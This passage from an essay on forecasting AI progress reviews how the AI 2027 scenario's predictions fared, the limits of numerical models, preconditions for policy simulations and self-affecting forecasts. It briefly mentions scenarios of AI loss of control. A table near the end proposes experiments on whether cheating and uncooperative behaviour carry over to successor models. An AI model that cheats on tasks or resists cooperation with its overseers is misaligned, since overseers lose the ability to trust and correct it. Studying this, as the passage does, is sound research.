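*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of AI progress with specific dates and many numbers that readers can check. It draws on a timelines model but is not itself a simulation. In the scenario, coding is fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year.

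In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by pace, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario. It put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. METR's time horizons advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on its originally published graph, which contained an error.

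By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the change came from dropping some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise, though they suspect the survey was a poor choice. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd uses the forecasters' own range for the overall pace, but adds a revenue comparison in which the scenario's forecast was too low.

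| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue at a yearly rate of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The same, $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Chinese AI about six months behind by mid-2026 | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
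| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading company secure against top criminal groups and insiders by mid-2026 | Probably not, given what AI agents can do |

In November the forecasters' assessment changed again. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. This put reality ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for an explosion, although it had been behind on most graded measures in August. A single figure for pace cannot show both results. The November result depends on one company and on an estimate with a wide range.

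Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters' move to earlier dates is in the right direction, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and points out that small changes in acceleration move the dates a lot. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives every prediction its own page with evidence for and against. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves each change of status. The tracker partly calibrates its verdicts against the AI Futures Project's grading, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

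The scenario predicted revenue and the direction of events well, and politics less well. Its boldest claims, about automated research, superintelligence and loss of control, concern 2027 and later. A good score up to late 2026 makes the forecasters more credible but doesn't test those claims.

### Whether numbers add false precision

An old objection to system dynamics is that numbers make vague ideas look settled. A public trust value of 0.6 looks like a measurement even if someone made it up. The AI Safety Camp team replies that being specific is different from being confident. While building their model, team members noticed assumptions they had never examined, and became uncomfortable with them once they had to make them exact enough to calculate with. They also found more things they knew they did not know.

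Wang and Wong's model supports this reply. Because they wrote down the equations, a reader can trace the final employment rate to two numbers and see how weakly supported those numbers are. A reader could not do this with a purely verbal claim that AI will put a quarter of people out of work.

But the people who build the model learn most from this exercise. Others often see only a chart or a date. More than seven months after publication, the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. *The Limits to Growth* included a table showing how soon growing use would exhaust the reserves of gold, oil and other resources known at the time. For decades, critics quoted its figures as if they were predictions of when those resources would run out.

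Modellers can reduce this risk by rounding their results and publishing runs with opposite outcomes side by side. In the joined example, showing a minister only one of the two final margins, 0.77 or 1.20, would mislead them.

### Conditions for use in policy

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (April 2026), Luo, Arora and Guirado set out what should happen before simulations guide decisions. They discuss simulations in which language models play the parts of people, but much of the paper applies to simpler models too. They worry about honest error, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not choose. They also worry about misuse, since a simulation of a crowd can improve evacuation plans or help an attacker do the most harm.

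They ask for three things:

- Decision-makers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Such a model should carry weight only if its developers have checked it against what those communities report, calibrated it with their participation and disclosed what it cannot capture.
- Developers should not simulate populations without their participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal chance to contest the interpretation.
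- Nobody should use a simulation without accountability. The official record should show who commissioned it, chose its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning party should not control the validation, and people whom the decision affects need a way to challenge it.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and keep updating reports on how they built and validated a simulation, who should interpret it, and how its past uses turned out.

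The demand for accountability applies almost unchanged to models of AI, and current practice falls short of it. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, and Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, although METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Participation is harder to apply to a model that represents the whole public as one stock, but the need for it is similar. Displaced workers might know better than a modeller whether they would retrain, protest or give up. Misuse is also a concern, since a model of how scandals spread could help a government suppress them.

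The conditions include no standard of accuracy, so a model could meet all of them and still be badly wrong. Meeting them would also take time, which is scarce if AI is advancing fast. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to guess, openly or not, whether advanced AI will arrive before the degree pays off. This is a good reason to state the guess, but a weaker reason to trust a detailed model over a simple one, because a rough probability is often enough for the decision.

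### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about AI, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict, because governments and companies can react to them. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60% if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower that chance by half a point. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%, so the forecast is double the true figure. Publishing 40% lowers it only to 40%, so that forecast is accurate but leaves people in more danger than publishing 60% would.

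Publishing a forecast can also raise the risk it describes, if rivals respond by hurrying to get ahead. If the risk starts at 30% and rises by half a percentage point for each point in the published forecast, the only accurate forecast is 60%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether readers will slow down or race can't tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, not to recommend a course of action. Some of them now want to prevent what they forecast. In December, Lifland called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Since August, he and his colleagues have made their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not been clear about whether this condition applied, and some of them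 had assumed the opposite of what their documents implied.

The condition makes the forecast well defined but harder to test. If developers slow down and superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Modellers can still test the relationships within it, such as how much a given AI system speeds up research with a given amount of computing power, because these should hold whether or not governments intervene.

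### Measurements that would constrain the models most

The most valuable measurements are those that could reverse a model's result.

| What to measure | How | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether misbehaviour passes to successor models | Train successors on records with and without accepted cheats, for several generations | In EleutherAI's model, whether the uncooperative share ends near 25% or under 2% |
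| How research speed responds to better AI | Track progress, at several companies, before and after a sudden change such as a delayed training run | Whether capability explodes, and whether delays cost days or weeks |
| The size and timing of individual improvements | Keep dated internal logs that outside auditors can read | How much warning an explosion would give |
| What people do after a scandal | Survey the same people repeatedly, and record regulators' budgets and AI sales | In the joined example, whether lost trust lowers or raises the control margin |
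| Skill without AI | Test professionals regularly without assistance, alongside a comparison group | Whether the ability to check AI fades within years or only as experts retire |

Inheritance between models is probably the best thing to test first. Developers could run the experiment on small models now, and the result would replace a parameter that EleutherAI had to assume. Research speed matters as much but is harder to isolate. Anthropic's postponed training run offers a way to test it, because Lifland's estimate of two to three days implies that research should hardly slow while the new model is unavailable. If research slows a lot, the structure of his model is wrong, whatever its parameters. Other things will change in the same weeks, so one delay at one company would not be conclusive.

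The surveys and skill tests need to start before a scandal occurs or a profession comes to rely on AI, because researchers who start later will have no baseline to compare their results with.
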